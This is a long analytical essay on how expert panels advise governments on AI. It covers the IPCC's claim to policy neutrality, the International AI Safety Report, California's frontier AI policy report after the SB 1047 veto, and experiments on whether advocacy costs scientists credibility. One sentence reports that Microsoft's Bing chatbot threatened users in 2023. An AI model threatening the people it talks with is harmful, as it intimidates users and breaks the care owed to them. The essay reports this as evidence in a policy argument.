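The IPCC calls its work "policy-relevant and yet policy-neutral, never policy-prescriptive". The philosophers Joyce Havstad and Matthew Brown concluded that the claim to neutrality was seriously misleading and had harmed the panel's image. Mahony, drawing on their work, says that in practice the panel tells governments that something needs to be done and what they might do, but not what to do. A government that would rather do nothing won't regard that as neutral.

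Brown and Havstad, in *The Disconnect Problem, Scientific Authority, and Climate Policy*, explain why the label "policy-neutral" can do harm. The usual models of science advice assign facts to scientists and values to politicians. Since values enter the science anyway, anyone who influences the process can present their own values with the authority of objective science. Brown and Havstad compare this to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the agency meant to regulate it. They also cite Pielke's view that the simplest of these models, in which science comes first and policy follows, works only where the science is fairly certain and people share the same values. With AI, the science is still uncertain and people hold different values.

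People also disagree about where neutrality ends. The IPCC's third assessment included a diagram, known as the "burning embers", that uses colour to show the temperatures at which different climate impacts become serious. Mahony reports that a reviewer for the US government thought it came too close to prescribing policy, while others thought it far too conservative about when the danger begins. When governments met to approve a later version, the UK proposed removing its dotted lines so that it would appear scientifically neutral.

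Gundersen interviewed IPCC authors for *Value-Free yet Policy-Relevant?* and found that they accept the ideal of value-free science, but that it is in tension with their sense of moral responsibility and their wish to be useful to policymakers.

Both AI reports are clearly relevant to policy. The International AI Safety Report mostly avoids prescribing it, but whether the UN Panel's preliminary report does is less clear. At the launch, Ressa said the report's "strongest directional claim" was that governments urgently need to shift from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it. A country that relies on ordering platforms to delete posts would take that as criticism of its policy.

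Neither report is neutral if that means helping no side of the debate. They come closer if it means only that the writers did not set out to favour a side, but even then a report can contain advice that goes unnoticed. Bengio, for example, told reporters that "the important scientific point" was that several futures were plausible and everyone should prepare for them. That several futures are plausible is a finding, but that everyone should prepare for them is a rule for making decisions, and it gives a lot of weight to unlikely disasters.

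### What consensus leaves out

Ressa called the UN Panel's agreed findings "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", and the history of the IPCC partly supports her. Mahony describes a dispute over the IPCC's fourth assessment, which left out the more extreme projections of sea-level rise because they were so uncertain. Critics objected that people who run coastal cities would want to know about a possible rise of seven metres, however unlikely. A later study of the IPCC's projections concluded that the panel's procedures make it "err on the side of least drama".

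Consensus is most likely to understate a risk when the danger is severe but improbable and the experts disagree about it. Suppose that 30 members of a 40-member panel put the chance of some disaster at 1%, and the other 10 at 25%. The average is 7%, but the strongest statement they can all sign is that the chance is at least 1%. A government that acts only on risks above 5% would act on the average but not on the agreed statement.

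But the same procedure removes reassuring claims too. A member who expected AI progress to stall would have had trouble getting that into the text, and Bengio told reporters there was no evidence that AI had already reached a plateau. The agreed text may express nearly as much concern as the least worried members would accept. Ressa's description is accurate only if the negotiations removed more alarm than reassurance, which is plausible but hard to check without the drafts.

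Consensus guards best against overstatement when the members of a panel are likely to make different mistakes. A specialist who exaggerates the dangers in their own field then has to convince economists and doctors who have no stake in it. Consensus helps much less if all the members rely on the same few company disclosures, because they can easily repeat one company's error.

A panel can avoid much of this problem by publishing its disagreements. Bengio and colleagues do this for jobs, reporting that some economists expect new work to replace what AI takes over, while others expect large falls in employment and wages. In the invented case above, the panel could publish all 40 estimates, which would be at least as neutral as the agreed sentence and would give governments much more information.

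### How findings become advice

Readers may take even a carefully neutral sentence as a recommendation. A heading in the 2026 executive summary states that layering several approaches "offers more robust risk management". IISD (2026), a think tank on sustainable development, wrote that the report "recommends layering multiple approaches", and a magazine article about the launch also presented layering safety measures as a recommendation. IISD also wrote that the report "calls for" stronger infrastructure and tools to detect AI-generated content, though Bengio and colleagues had only listed these as examples of measures that build resilience.

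These mistakes are understandable. "More robust" is praise, and it gives anyone who wants robust risk management a reason to use several layers. The summary leaves out the cost of the extra layers, which people are likely to disagree about. A developer could accept the finding and still think a third round of testing was not worth the money. The sentence would have been harder to read as advice if the summary had given the costs along with the benefits.

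Politicians have less reason to be careful. At the launch of the UN Panel's report, Ressa summarised the evidence dilemma by saying that policy fails both when it waits for evidence and when it acts without it. Guterres called for action without waiting and mentioned only the danger of waiting. He based this call on "a single lesson", that governments and people will have less say the further AI advances without shared rules. He was entitled to make it as Secretary-General, but he did so while presenting the Panel's work, and many people will have taken it as the Panel's conclusion.

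### The chair's two roles

Bengio tries to prevent this kind of confusion by saying when he is speaking only as a researcher. He did this when he discussed international agreement in his February interview with Transformer, but apparently not when he made the remark that supplied the headline, that slow progress in managing the risks "puts the ball in the hands of the policymakers".

The roles were harder to separate at the UN briefing. Ressa marked one remark as "me speaking not as a panel chair" and then said journalists would have to take the facts to the public if governments did not act. Bengio said that as a researcher he was agnostic about how soon AI might start to speed up its own development, but that his role was to warn that "this could happen and we're not ready". It isn't clear which role he meant. The IPCC is stricter and expects its spokespeople to avoid public statements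 that could sound like advocacy.

The chair's opinions could affect the content of the International AI Safety Report, because someone convinced that a danger is close may accept weaker evidence of it without noticing. The choice of colleagues provides some protection. Sayash Kapoor is in the writing group and Arvind Narayanan is a senior adviser, and their book *AI Snake Oil* argues that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful. Only the drafts and the reviewers' comments could show whether this protection was enough.

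Public advocacy could also change how readers see a report even if it has not affected the content, and experiments could test this. But openness can help readers, because those who know what Bengio thinks at least know which kind of bias to look for. Rudner thought that scientists become more objective by being precise about the value judgements they make, and that ignoring those judgements only leaves the judgements uncontrolled.

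### Whether asking for evidence first favours inaction

A report that recommends nothing leaves existing rules in place until somebody decides to change them, which makes the standard of proof politically important. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that too high a standard favours inaction. One of its examples is Newsom's veto of SB 1047, in which he said that regulation must rest on empirical evidence.

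Casper and colleagues give several reasons why the available evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose, and Microsoft never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and others have no precedent. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it, and engineers discounted the warnings partly because of that record. Industries have also exploited uncertainty. Casper and colleagues quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence".

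Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a requirement to print nutrition labels is a process rule. Casper and colleagues accept that weak evidence can be a good reason to delay substantive rules, but they consider it a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because process rules produce the missing evidence. They list 15 goals for such rules, including registration of models, independent risk assessments, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. By their count in February 2025, the EU had fully met nine of these goals and the United States one.

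Among academic work, Casper and colleagues mainly criticized a 2024 article by Bommasani and 16 other researchers, who wanted a high standard of evidence for "highly committal policy". They found its proposals too vague and pointed out that five of its authors, including Fei-Fei Li, had industry ties not disclosed in the article.

The two sides have since moved closer together. In 2025, Bommasani and a larger group that included Cuéllar, Chayes and Singer from the California project published a new version, which listed many of the authors' industry ties. They acknowledged that companies had used demands for evidence to justify inaction, and gave tobacco and fossil fuels as examples. Like the proposals in the California report, most of theirs were for rules that produce evidence, and these proposals largely overlap with the list of process rules.

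The remaining disagreement is mainly about the burdens that rules impose. Bommasani's group wants policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger AI adds to that of existing technologies, and not to rely solely on training computation to decide which developers a rule covers. Casper and colleagues reply that forecasts of marginal risk will always be partly speculative. They defend computation thresholds for process rules on the grounds that the worst result is some unnecessary paperwork, which they call "practically negligible". The burden might not be negligible for a small company, especially if the rule required an independent audit.

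The comparison with tobacco is also weaker than it seems. By 1965 there was already strong evidence that smoking caused cancer, and the industry was disputing it in bad faith. For some AI risks the evidence is thin, and a person can honestly ask for more. Casper and colleagues argue more convincingly that governments will not get that evidence from companies without asking for it.

Casper and Bommasani are both in the writing group of the 2026 International AI Safety Report. They can presumably work together on an account of the evidence dilemma because the account leaves open how much evidence a law needs.

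## How California's report moved from evidence to principles

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy originated in September 2024, when Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill written by state senator Scott Wiener, and asked three experts to help work out what should replace it. The experts used much of the same evidence as the International AI Safety Report, but they also gave advice, which required judgements that the evidence alone could not supply.

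### The veto of SB 1047

The bill in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and cost over $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and publish a safety protocol. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

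Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state attorney general within 72 hours. Penalties for the most serious violations could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30% for repeat violations. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved the state's detailed rules. Axios reported that Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic cautiously supported it.

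Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected mainly to how the bill chose its targets. He thought that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. The bill would also have applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting. He also complained that the bill was "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities".

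However, Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe, that developers must adopt safety protocols, and that consequences for bad actors "must be clear and enforceable". He had therefore already decided, in principle, that the state would act early, which the evidence dilemma leaves as an open question. The experts were to help decide how the state should act.

In *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), the California Governor's Office said that Li, Cuéllar and Chayes would help the state develop "workable guardrails" and analyse where frontier models were heading. In the same announcement, Chayes offered both science and policy recommendations. That December, the three described a more academic project in the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models' *Update from the Co-Leads* (2024). They planned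 a review of recent research, a draft in early 2025, a round of comments, and a final report by the summer.

### Who wrote and reviewed it

Twenty-three people from Stanford, Berkeley or the Carnegie Endowment worked on the report: the three leaders, two lead writers, five senior advisers and 13 other writers and editors. Another 24 experts reviewed the draft, nearly half of them also from Stanford or Berkeley. Together they formed a much smaller group than the one behind the International AI Safety Report, with no government nominees and no company reviewers at that stage. A group like this can probably agree on advice more easily, but it represents fewer points of view.

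Bommasani, Singer, Cuéllar and Bengio all contributed to both projects, as did Arvind Narayanan, who reviewed the California draft. Bengio's role matters most because he chaired the 2025 edition that the California group relied on. He was well placed to notice if they had misread it, but his involvement is also a reason not to treat the two reports as independent.

### Evidence from the international report

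Bommasani and colleagues took their basic account of what AI can do from the 2025 International AI Safety Report rather than making a fresh assessment. They also adopted its division of risks into misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks such as job losses. They drew on it to separate harms with established evidence, such as scams, biased outputs and fake intimate images, from those with growing but incomplete evidence, such as AI-assisted biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts think the second group of harms is decades away, while others think it could arrive within months.

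After describing this disagreement, the California group recommended that policymakers focus on marginal risk. The 2026 international report is more neutral about this approach, and expert disagreement isn't by itself a reason to prefer it. A government could reasonably focus on the total risk or the worst plausible outcome instead.

The group also added newer evidence, much of it from the companies. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards because it could not rule out that the model needed them, and Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had crossed an early warning threshold for help with cyberattacks. Relying on companies' own reports is awkward for a group arguing that the public should not have to, but it also supports the argument, because the state had few other sources.

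Bommasani and colleagues gave Newsom less analysis of AI's trajectory than he had asked for. They made no forecast of their own and reported partial evidence for slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress. They argued that evidence should include simulations, theory and history as well as harms that have already happened. As they point out, nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great damage.

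### Lessons from the internet, tobacco and energy

Three historical cases support most of the general principles. The first is the early internet, whose designers built it for a small group of people who trusted one another. In 1988, graduate student Robert Tappan Morris released a program meant to count the machines on the network, but it got out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. A court convicted Morris, but the weaknesses remained, and by the time the internet became a commercial network they were very hard to remove. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that governments should think about safety early, while designs are still easy to change.

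The California Report on Frontier AI Policy uses the history of tobacco to argue that AI companies should disclose what they know about risks and that someone independent should check it. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they emphasised doubt. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only a one-line warning on each packet. The companies' secrecy eventually led to a 1998 legal settlement that cost them an estimated $200 billion or more over 25 years.

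The energy industry also knew more than it told the public. A 1968 report for the American Petroleum Institute linked carbon dioxide to melting ice caps and rising seas, but in 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger. Bommasani and colleagues use this case to argue for outside assessment. They also use it to defend simulations as evidence, because ExxonMobil's internal models predicted global warming quite accurately.

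California's report says its comparison of AI companies to tobacco and oil companies isn't meant to suggest that they have the same motives. Some people who commented on the draft still found the comparison unfair, since AI developers already publish safety reports and let outsiders test their models.

The group's choice of cases is a bigger problem. It looked for moments when regulation could have changed the outcome, which is a sensible way to study missed opportunities but cannot show how often early rules do harm. Regulation worked in all three of the shorter examples, on pesticides, building codes and seat belts, and none of the six cases is about a government that held back a new technology by regulating it too early. The cases are good evidence that a company with money at stake should not be the only source of information about its product, but weaker evidence that California had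 to act soon.

### From missing information to disclosure

The report's argument for disclosure starts from the 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scored 14 major developers on how much they tell the public. They averaged 47% for information about risks, 31% for how they reduce those risks, and 15% for how their models affect people after release. Bommasani, the report's lead writer, was also the first author of the index, so he had helped decide what counts as transparent.

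A low score shows that companies publish little, but not that the law should make them publish more. To reach that conclusion, Bommasani and colleagues need two other premises. One is that journalists, researchers and officials would use the information to find harms and hold companies to account. The other is that companies could disclose much more before they had to sacrifice privacy, security or trade secrets, partly because they already produce much of the information for their own use. Bommasani and colleagues write that the industry is not at the "Pareto frontier", an economist's term for the point where improving one thing means giving up some of another.

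The second premise is plausible, but the group's members say they "strongly believe" it and do not measure the costs. It is also the premise companies are most likely to dispute. From these premises, the group concludes that developers should be required to publish information, and it identifies five areas where more information is desirable: how developers acquire data, manage risks, secure their models, and test them before release, and what happens after release.

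Developers can disclose only what they know, and Bommasani and colleagues doubt that developers fully understand their own models. The group therefore argues for outside evaluators, who are more numerous and varied than a company's staff and have no commercial ties to it. The main obstacle the group identifies is that companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so a researcher who finds a flaw risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, over 350 researchers and advocates signed a letter asking for a "safe harbor", meaning legal protection for such research, and the California group supports the idea.

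Employees may know things that neither the company nor an outside tester will reveal. Many existing laws protect only those who report illegal acts, but a company could release a model in breach of its own safety policy without breaking any law. Bommasani and colleagues therefore suggest that policymakers "may consider" protecting people who report a wider range of problems. They are more cautious here than on outside assessment, which they call "essential". They set out the benefits and drawbacks of protecting contractors too, but leave the choice open.

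### From training computation to advice on thresholds

Newsom had asked in his veto message whether a law should select models by the cost and computation of their training or by the risks they pose. Bommasani and colleagues compare possible criteria by how early they become available, how easy they are to measure and whether outsiders can check them. Training computation does fairly well because developers can estimate it before training starts, which gives them time to prepare, and there are accepted ways to calculate it.

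However, training compute is a poor guide to risk. Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation, so any fixed threshold soon goes out of date. Newer models also do more of their computing when they answer questions, which a training threshold does not include. Nor does the threshold account for who uses a model or what for.

Suppose a law covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations. One company uses twice that amount to build a model that only its own accountants use. Another uses a third of the threshold to build a model that is very good at finding security flaws, partly because it was trained on a stronger model's answers. Millions of people download it. The law would cover the accountants' model and miss the more dangerous one.

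Capability tests and real-world impact are closer to what regulators care about, but developers get test results only after training and learn about impact only after release, too late for regulators to require precautions during training. It is also unclear which tests to trust, and a developer who lets anyone download a model may not know who is using it. Bommasani and colleagues therefore advise that computation, if governments use it at all, may work best as an easy first filter to find models that deserve a closer look. They add that regulators should be able to replace the measure as well as update the threshold.

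SB 1047 would have followed only part of this advice. A state agency would have updated the computation figure every year, but the bill's threshold relied only on computation and cost. Bommasani and colleagues describe the threshold as based on cost alone, omitting the minimum of 10^26 operations.

This argument depends less on contested values than the argument for disclosure does, because anyone who wants rules to be based on risk can agree that a poor measure of risk should not be the only test. But readers can easily miss the conditions attached to the advice. Inside Global Tech, a blog by the law firm Covington, noted that computation thresholds may be the "most attractive option" but left out the warning against using them alone. Bommasani and colleagues had used that phrase only to compare computation with other measures of cost.

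### The guidance on adverse events

The group's guidance on adverse event reporting is more specific. The group says a government-run system should start with narrow criteria, require reports from developers, and accept voluntary ones from users. It also says agencies with relevant expertise should see the reports and use their existing powers where they can.

Bommasani and colleagues include some unfavourable evidence about similar systems in other fields. The US government's mandatory programme for reporting cyber incidents is estimated to cost several billion dollars over ten years, and many people in medicine fail to report even when they have to. They still expect the benefits to outweigh these drawbacks, mainly because early reports can prevent much more expensive failures.

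One of those benefits is discovering harms that nobody expected, and a narrow list of reportable events makes that less likely at first. Voluntary reports from users could help if the system accepts events that are not on the list. The group would rather miss some early warnings than overwhelm officials with trivial ones, which is reasonable but is a judgement about which mistake is worse.

Bommasani and colleagues also suggest that a developer who tests a model thoroughly before release and publishes a summary could be exempt from mandatory reporting. This is harder to defend. It would reward testing, but incident reports are most useful when the tests have missed something, and the state might not hear about those cases.

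### What changed after the March draft

The group published its draft on 18 March 2025 and accepted comments until 8 April. It received more than 60, and academia, industry and civil society each sent at least a quarter of them. Bommasani and colleagues summarised the comments without naming anyone, but several organisations published their own comments.

A common complaint was that the draft was too vague. Jonathan Mehta Stein, who chairs the advocacy group California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, told CalMatters (2025) that the draft mainly urged the state to wait and see. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2025) was much more positive but warned that loosely worded transparency demands lead to token disclosures. It wanted developers to publish enough detail for others to repeat their tests, and asked the working group to consider incentives for developers to give outside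 evaluators access before release.

Arnold, Bullock and colleagues (2025), in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, argued that whistleblowers should have protection when they report a danger to the public, even if nobody has broken a law or company policy. They also warned against safe harbors that would shield developers from lawsuits. Bommasani and colleagues summarised comments in which some people raised concerns about the cost of reporting for companies, and a few doubted that California had the expertise to regulate AI at all.

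In the final version, the group added new evidence of risk and more on how state rules fit with federal ones. It acknowledged CDT's point that forced disclosure might conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. It also clarified that its safe harbor was for outside researchers, not AI companies, discussed whistleblowers who are not employees, and strengthened its case against relying only on computation. These changes fit the published comments well, though outsiders cannot tell which submission led to which change.

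The group did not add the precise definitions of "incident" and "harm" that some had requested, and it listed no change on access before release. It said it still disagreed with many of the criticisms. The consultation did more to improve the arguments than to make the advice specific.

When the final report came out on 17 June, Congress was considering a ten-year ban on state AI laws. In *As Trump moves to decimate state AI laws* (2025), the California Governor's Office presented the report as part of Newsom's resistance to Donald Trump and said it "includes recommendations". The experts had been more careful, offering principles that officials "could consider".

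### What the report left open

The principles leave legislators a lot to decide, as the table shows.

| Subject | What Bommasani and colleagues advise | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Require developers to publish information, with five areas as priorities | How much detail, how often, and the penalty for not doing so |
| Outside evaluation | Protect independent researchers from bans and lawsuits | Who qualifies, and whether developers must give access before release |
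| Whistleblowers | Consider protecting reports of dangers that break no law | Whether contractors qualify, and how to enforce the protection |
| Adverse events | Start narrow, with mandatory reports from developers and voluntary ones from users | The definition of an event, the deadline and the responsible agency |
| Thresholds | Do not rely on company size or on computation alone | Which measures to combine, and the figures |

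In a footnote on whistleblowers, the group says it chose not to explore enforcement, although it calls the subject essential. The closest it comes to discussing the "clear and enforceable" consequences that Newsom called for in his veto message is a short passage on pesticides, which credits fines and financial support together.

The lack of detail probably helped the report politically. Wiener praised the draft and told CalMatters that his office was considering which recommendations to include in his new bill, SB 53. Newsom, who had vetoed Wiener's last bill, could present the same report as his own initiative. If the experts had proposed a fine and a regulator, they would have come close to writing a rival bill, and either man might have found the report harder to support.

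Some of the missing details were also not for AI experts to settle. The right fine depends on how strongly a state wants to deter violations and how much it minds driving companies away, and the choice of agency depends on budgets and staff. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), a July analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, described a bill meant to implement the group's recommendations. That version sent incident reports to the attorney general and left the size of the penalty blank. Developers now report through a portal run by the state's emergency office, according to the California Cybersecurity Integration Center's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Both arrangements are consistent with the group's principles.

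The failure to define an adverse event is harder to excuse. Bommasani and colleagues say that a reporting system must first have a clear definition, and some of them had already written advice for the federal government on the subject, so they were better placed than most legislators to suggest one. Without a definition, legislators could claim to start with narrow criteria whether their law covered only deaths or also covered minor financial losses.

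## What experiments show about advocacy and trust

Bengio and Ressa left recommendations out of the UN Panel's report partly because they expected advice to reduce trust in it. Over the past decade or so, communication researchers and psychologists have tested similar predictions by comparing people's reactions to scientists who make recommendations and scientists who don't. Most of these experiments are about climate scientists and the American public.

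### A climate scientist's Facebook post

In the summer of 2014, John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University asked 1,235 American adults to read a short biography of a fictional scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one Facebook post in which he promoted an interview about climate change. The post came in six versions. In the most neutral, Wilson reported recent findings, such as the level of carbon dioxide in the air. In others, he discussed the risks and benefits of several policies, called for action without specifying what kind, argued for limiting emissions from coal power plants, or argued for building more nuclear plants. Participants then rated his credibility and the scientific community's.

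Only the nuclear version hurt the scientist's credibility, according to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust*, written by a member of the team. Eos' *Scientist credibility unhurt by climate advocacy, study suggests* described that loss as slight. Kotcher and colleagues concluded in their 2017 paper, quoted in Pacific Standard's *Scientists Can Also Be Advocates Without Losing Credibility*, that climate scientists have "considerable latitude" to advocate.

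These readers found Wilson no more credible when he went through the risks and benefits of several policies without choosing one, as Pielke's honest broker would, than when he simply called for action.

Staying neutral also did not win over conservatives, who found Wilson less credible than other participants did whether or not he advocated anything. They may have been reacting to the subject, in which case leaving out the advice could not have helped.

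However, the experiment could easily have missed a small loss. Only about 200 people read each of the six versions, enough to reliably detect differences of roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more. A difference of 0.3 is fairly small compared with how much people's ratings vary. Participants also saw only a post promoting an interview, and they rated all six versions as more scientific than political. Readers might judge a hundred-page report that opens with a list of demands less favorably.

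### Which recommendations cost credibility

The nuclear result suggests that the content of a recommendation matters more than the act of recommending. Most of the same team tested this in a second experiment. Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017), in *Controversy matters*, showed 2,453 American adults an excerpt from a newspaper article by the same Dr Wilson about flu, marijuana, severe weather or climate change. For each topic, one version only described the dangers, a second added a proposal most people would accept, and a third added a controversial one. For flu, the mild proposal was a law to put up signs about hand washing, and the controversial one was a law requiring every American to get a yearly flu shot.

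Participants rated Wilson on nine qualities, including expertise, honesty and care for society, and the researchers averaged these into a score from 1 to 8. The table gives the change in that score compared with the version that only described the dangers. The figures come from a *Correction* that Beall and colleagues published in 2019 after finding small errors in their data, which did not alter the conclusions. An asterisk marks a change unlikely to arise by chance.

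| Topic | Effect of the mild proposal | Effect of the controversial proposal | How controversial readers found the latter (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | −0.38* | 3.64 |
| Climate change | +0.30* | −0.01 | 3.51 |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | −0.17 | 3.25 |
| Severe weather | +0.28* | +0.26* | 3.20 |

Mild proposals never significantly lowered Wilson's score, and twice they raised it. The flu-shot proposal did lower it, but modestly, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. About 57% of the time, a randomly chosen reader who saw that proposal would give Wilson a lower score than a randomly chosen reader who saw no proposal.

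Controversy can't be the whole explanation. Readers thought the controversial climate proposal nearly as contentious as compulsory flu shots, yet it barely lowered Wilson's average score. The controversial weather proposal, to restrict building on the coast, raised his score. Beall and colleagues suggest that readers minded the flu proposal more because it applied to everybody, whereas few people own land by the sea.

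If they are right, the public should have little objection to most of the measures in the California Report. A duty to report incidents affects only a handful of AI developers, much as a coastal building ban affects only a few landowners. For those developers, the duty is more like being told to get a flu shot, and an experiment on the general public can't show how they would react.

Beall and colleagues also asked why readers thought Wilson had written the article. Any proposal, mild or controversial, made readers more likely to think he wanted to persuade people, but those who thought so did not trust him less, and on flu and climate change they trusted him slightly more. Readers found him more credible if they believed he wanted to serve the public and less credible if they believed he wanted to promote himself. These results fit poorly with the view that people distrust an expert as soon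 as they notice an attempt to persuade them. But they are only correlations, and readers who already liked Wilson may have assumed he had better motives.

Two features of the experiment's design probably made the results more favorable to the advocate. When Wilson proposed a law, he also said that research showed it to be simple, inexpensive and effective, so those readers learned about a solution as well as a danger. The experiment also had nobody argue against him. When someone makes a real proposal to regulate AI developers, companies and politicians soon say that it is expensive and won't work.

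### Garden tiles and a professor's opinion

In *The effect of advocacy on perceived credibility of climate scientists*, Van Sebille, Weel and colleagues (2026) report an experiment in the Netherlands that used Pielke's terms. They took a text from a website where scientists answer questions about the climate and wrote two versions, one as a science arbiter and one as an issue advocate. Both explained that plants keep a city cooler than paving does. In the advocate's version, the fictional professor also urged readers to remove their garden tiles, said what the government should do and mentioned having removed the tiles at home.

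The 996 Dutch adults in the experiment rated the advocate's credibility at about 5.3 out of 7 and the arbiter's at about 5.1, a difference of roughly 0.2 standard deviations. The advocate scored higher mainly on sensitivity and concern for society, while ratings of expertise and trustworthiness hardly differed. Some of the difference may have come from the personal story rather than the advice, because the experiment changed both.

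The advocate did relatively better with readers who were worried about climate change and relatively worse with those who were not, a difference that is lost in the average. This is a disadvantage for a body such as the UN Panel, which needs approval from doubters more than it needs extra approval from people who already agree. The effect was weak, though, and gardens are not an especially divisive subject.

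The arbiter's text was less neutral than its label suggests, because both versions had a title stating that removing all tiles from Dutch gardens is good for the climate. Many people would take that as advice, just as IISD took a finding about layered safeguards for a recommendation. The advocate's text contained more pleading, but its readers felt no more called upon to green their gardens than the arbiter's readers did.

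### From advice to protest

Bengio and Ressa both campaign outside their work on the UN Panel. In *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism*, Thürmer, Braid and colleagues (2026) tested how public campaigning affects a scientist's credibility. They distinguish advocacy, in which experts recommend solutions through conventional channels, from activism, which is direct public action such as protests.

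In the first study, 491 Americans each read about two environmental scientists. One gave lectures and interviews, and the other went to rallies and wrote to politicians. Participants rated the activist slightly less competent (5.44 out of 7, against 5.65) and slightly more hypocritical. They agreed with both scientists' statements about equally.

The second study, with 636 people, compared a scientist who taught and did research with one arrested for trying to block a freight train. The difference in perceived expertise was about four times as large, at 0.63 standard deviations. Confidence in the scientist's findings fell from 8.15 to 6.71 out of 10, and trust in other scientists in the same field fell by a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were greater among people who already trusted science less, and smaller among people on the left.

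Thürmer and colleagues note that earlier experiments found no such effect, but that these compared different kinds of engagement and included no scientist who stayed out of politics altogether. Their own method probably makes the contrast sharper than it would be in real life, because each participant saw an activist and a non-activist one after the other, whereas few people read the UN Panel's report beside an identical one by scientists who never campaign.

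In the first study, the activist scientist said there was no strong divide between "my research world and my activist world", while the other claimed to speak "as a neutral expert". Participants were therefore judging a scientist who openly merged the two roles. Bengio tries to keep them apart by saying when he speaks only as a researcher, which resembles a remedy that Thürmer and colleagues propose but did not test.

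### Why endorsing a candidate is different

In these experiments, trust fell most after a political endorsement. In October 2020, the journal *Nature* endorsed Joe Biden for president. The following summer, Zhang told a random half of 4,260 Americans about the endorsement and the other half about the journal's new visual design (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023).

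Among Trump supporters, news of the endorsement lowered trust that *Nature* was well informed by 0.85 standard deviations, and trust that it was unbiased by 0.63. When Zhang offered participants articles about vaccines and new COVID variants, the news also reduced the share of Trump supporters who asked for the one from *Nature* by 14 percentage points, from 37%. Biden supporters' trust in the journal rose slightly. The endorsement changed almost no one's opinion of either candidate.

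Trump supporters' trust in American scientists in general also fell, but only by about 0.15 standard deviations. *A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise"* (Papadopolous, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reran Zhang's analysis on the original data, without a new experiment. It confirmed the damage to *Nature* but found weaker evidence of damage to scientists as a group. A separate study, described in The Conversation's *When scientific journals take sides during an election*, found that journal endorsements lowered trust in science, most of all among conservatives.

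Recommending a policy differs from endorsing a candidate, so these results are not a reason to avoid policy advice. Someone who recommends incident reporting takes a position on one question, and people in both parties can agree with it, while endorsing a candidate means taking a side on every question at once and telling half the country that it is voting for the wrong person. Computer scientists can also claim to know something about how AI fails, whereas a scientific journal has no special authority on who should be president.

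*Public perception of scientists* (2023) describes an experiment in which Americans compared invented candidates for a local post as scientific adviser. Overall, they preferred scientists with no party affiliation. But Republicans and Democrats each also liked scientists from their own party, and only Democrats put independents slightly ahead. The overall preference for neutrality may partly reflect each group trying to avoid the other's experts.

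Support for a measure can also come to look like support for a party after the experts have finished their report. The California group took no side between Newsom and Trump, but the governor's office presented the group's report as part of the resistance to Trump's plans for state AI laws. A reader who first heard of the report that way might react more like Zhang's participants than like Kotcher's.

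### Whether readers expected advice

Two of these experiments suggest that much of the loss of trust comes from surprise. Zhang asked participants beforehand how likely it was that *Nature* had endorsed anyone. Trump supporters who had thought it not at all likely lost two to three times as much trust as those who had been sure of it.

Beall and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which Rabinovich, Morton and Birney led some participants to believe that most climate scientists want to inform the public, and others to believe that most want to persuade it. An informative message raised trust in the first group and lowered it in the second. A persuasive message had the opposite effect. People seemed to object to messages that differed from what they had been led to expect, even when those messages were neutral.

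Newsom's office announced that the California experts would develop "workable guardrails", so anyone who had followed the matter expected advice. But the UN General Assembly promised governments a non-prescriptive summary. If the UN Panel made a recommendation identical to one from the California experts, it would probably lose more trust than they would, because it would be breaking that promise. A warm reception for California's principles is therefore weak evidence that the UN Panel could safely adopt some of its own.

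How far this applies depends on whether readers know the panel's mandate. Diplomats certainly do, but most people have never heard of resolution 79/325 and may base their expectations of a UN panel on their opinion of the UN.

### What people say they want

A survey can establish what people think scientists ought to do, but not how they will react when a scientist does it, which is what experiments test.

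People generally say they approve of advocacy. *Majority of German citizens, US citizens and climate scientists support policy advocacy* (Cologna, Knutti and colleagues, 2021) surveyed about 900 people and found that 70% of Germans and 74% of Americans thought climate scientists should actively advocate specific climate policies. It also asked about a hypothetical scientist who did so. According to van Sebille and colleagues' summary, advocacy made the scientist seem less objective but no less honest or trustworthy, and more concerned with society's interests.

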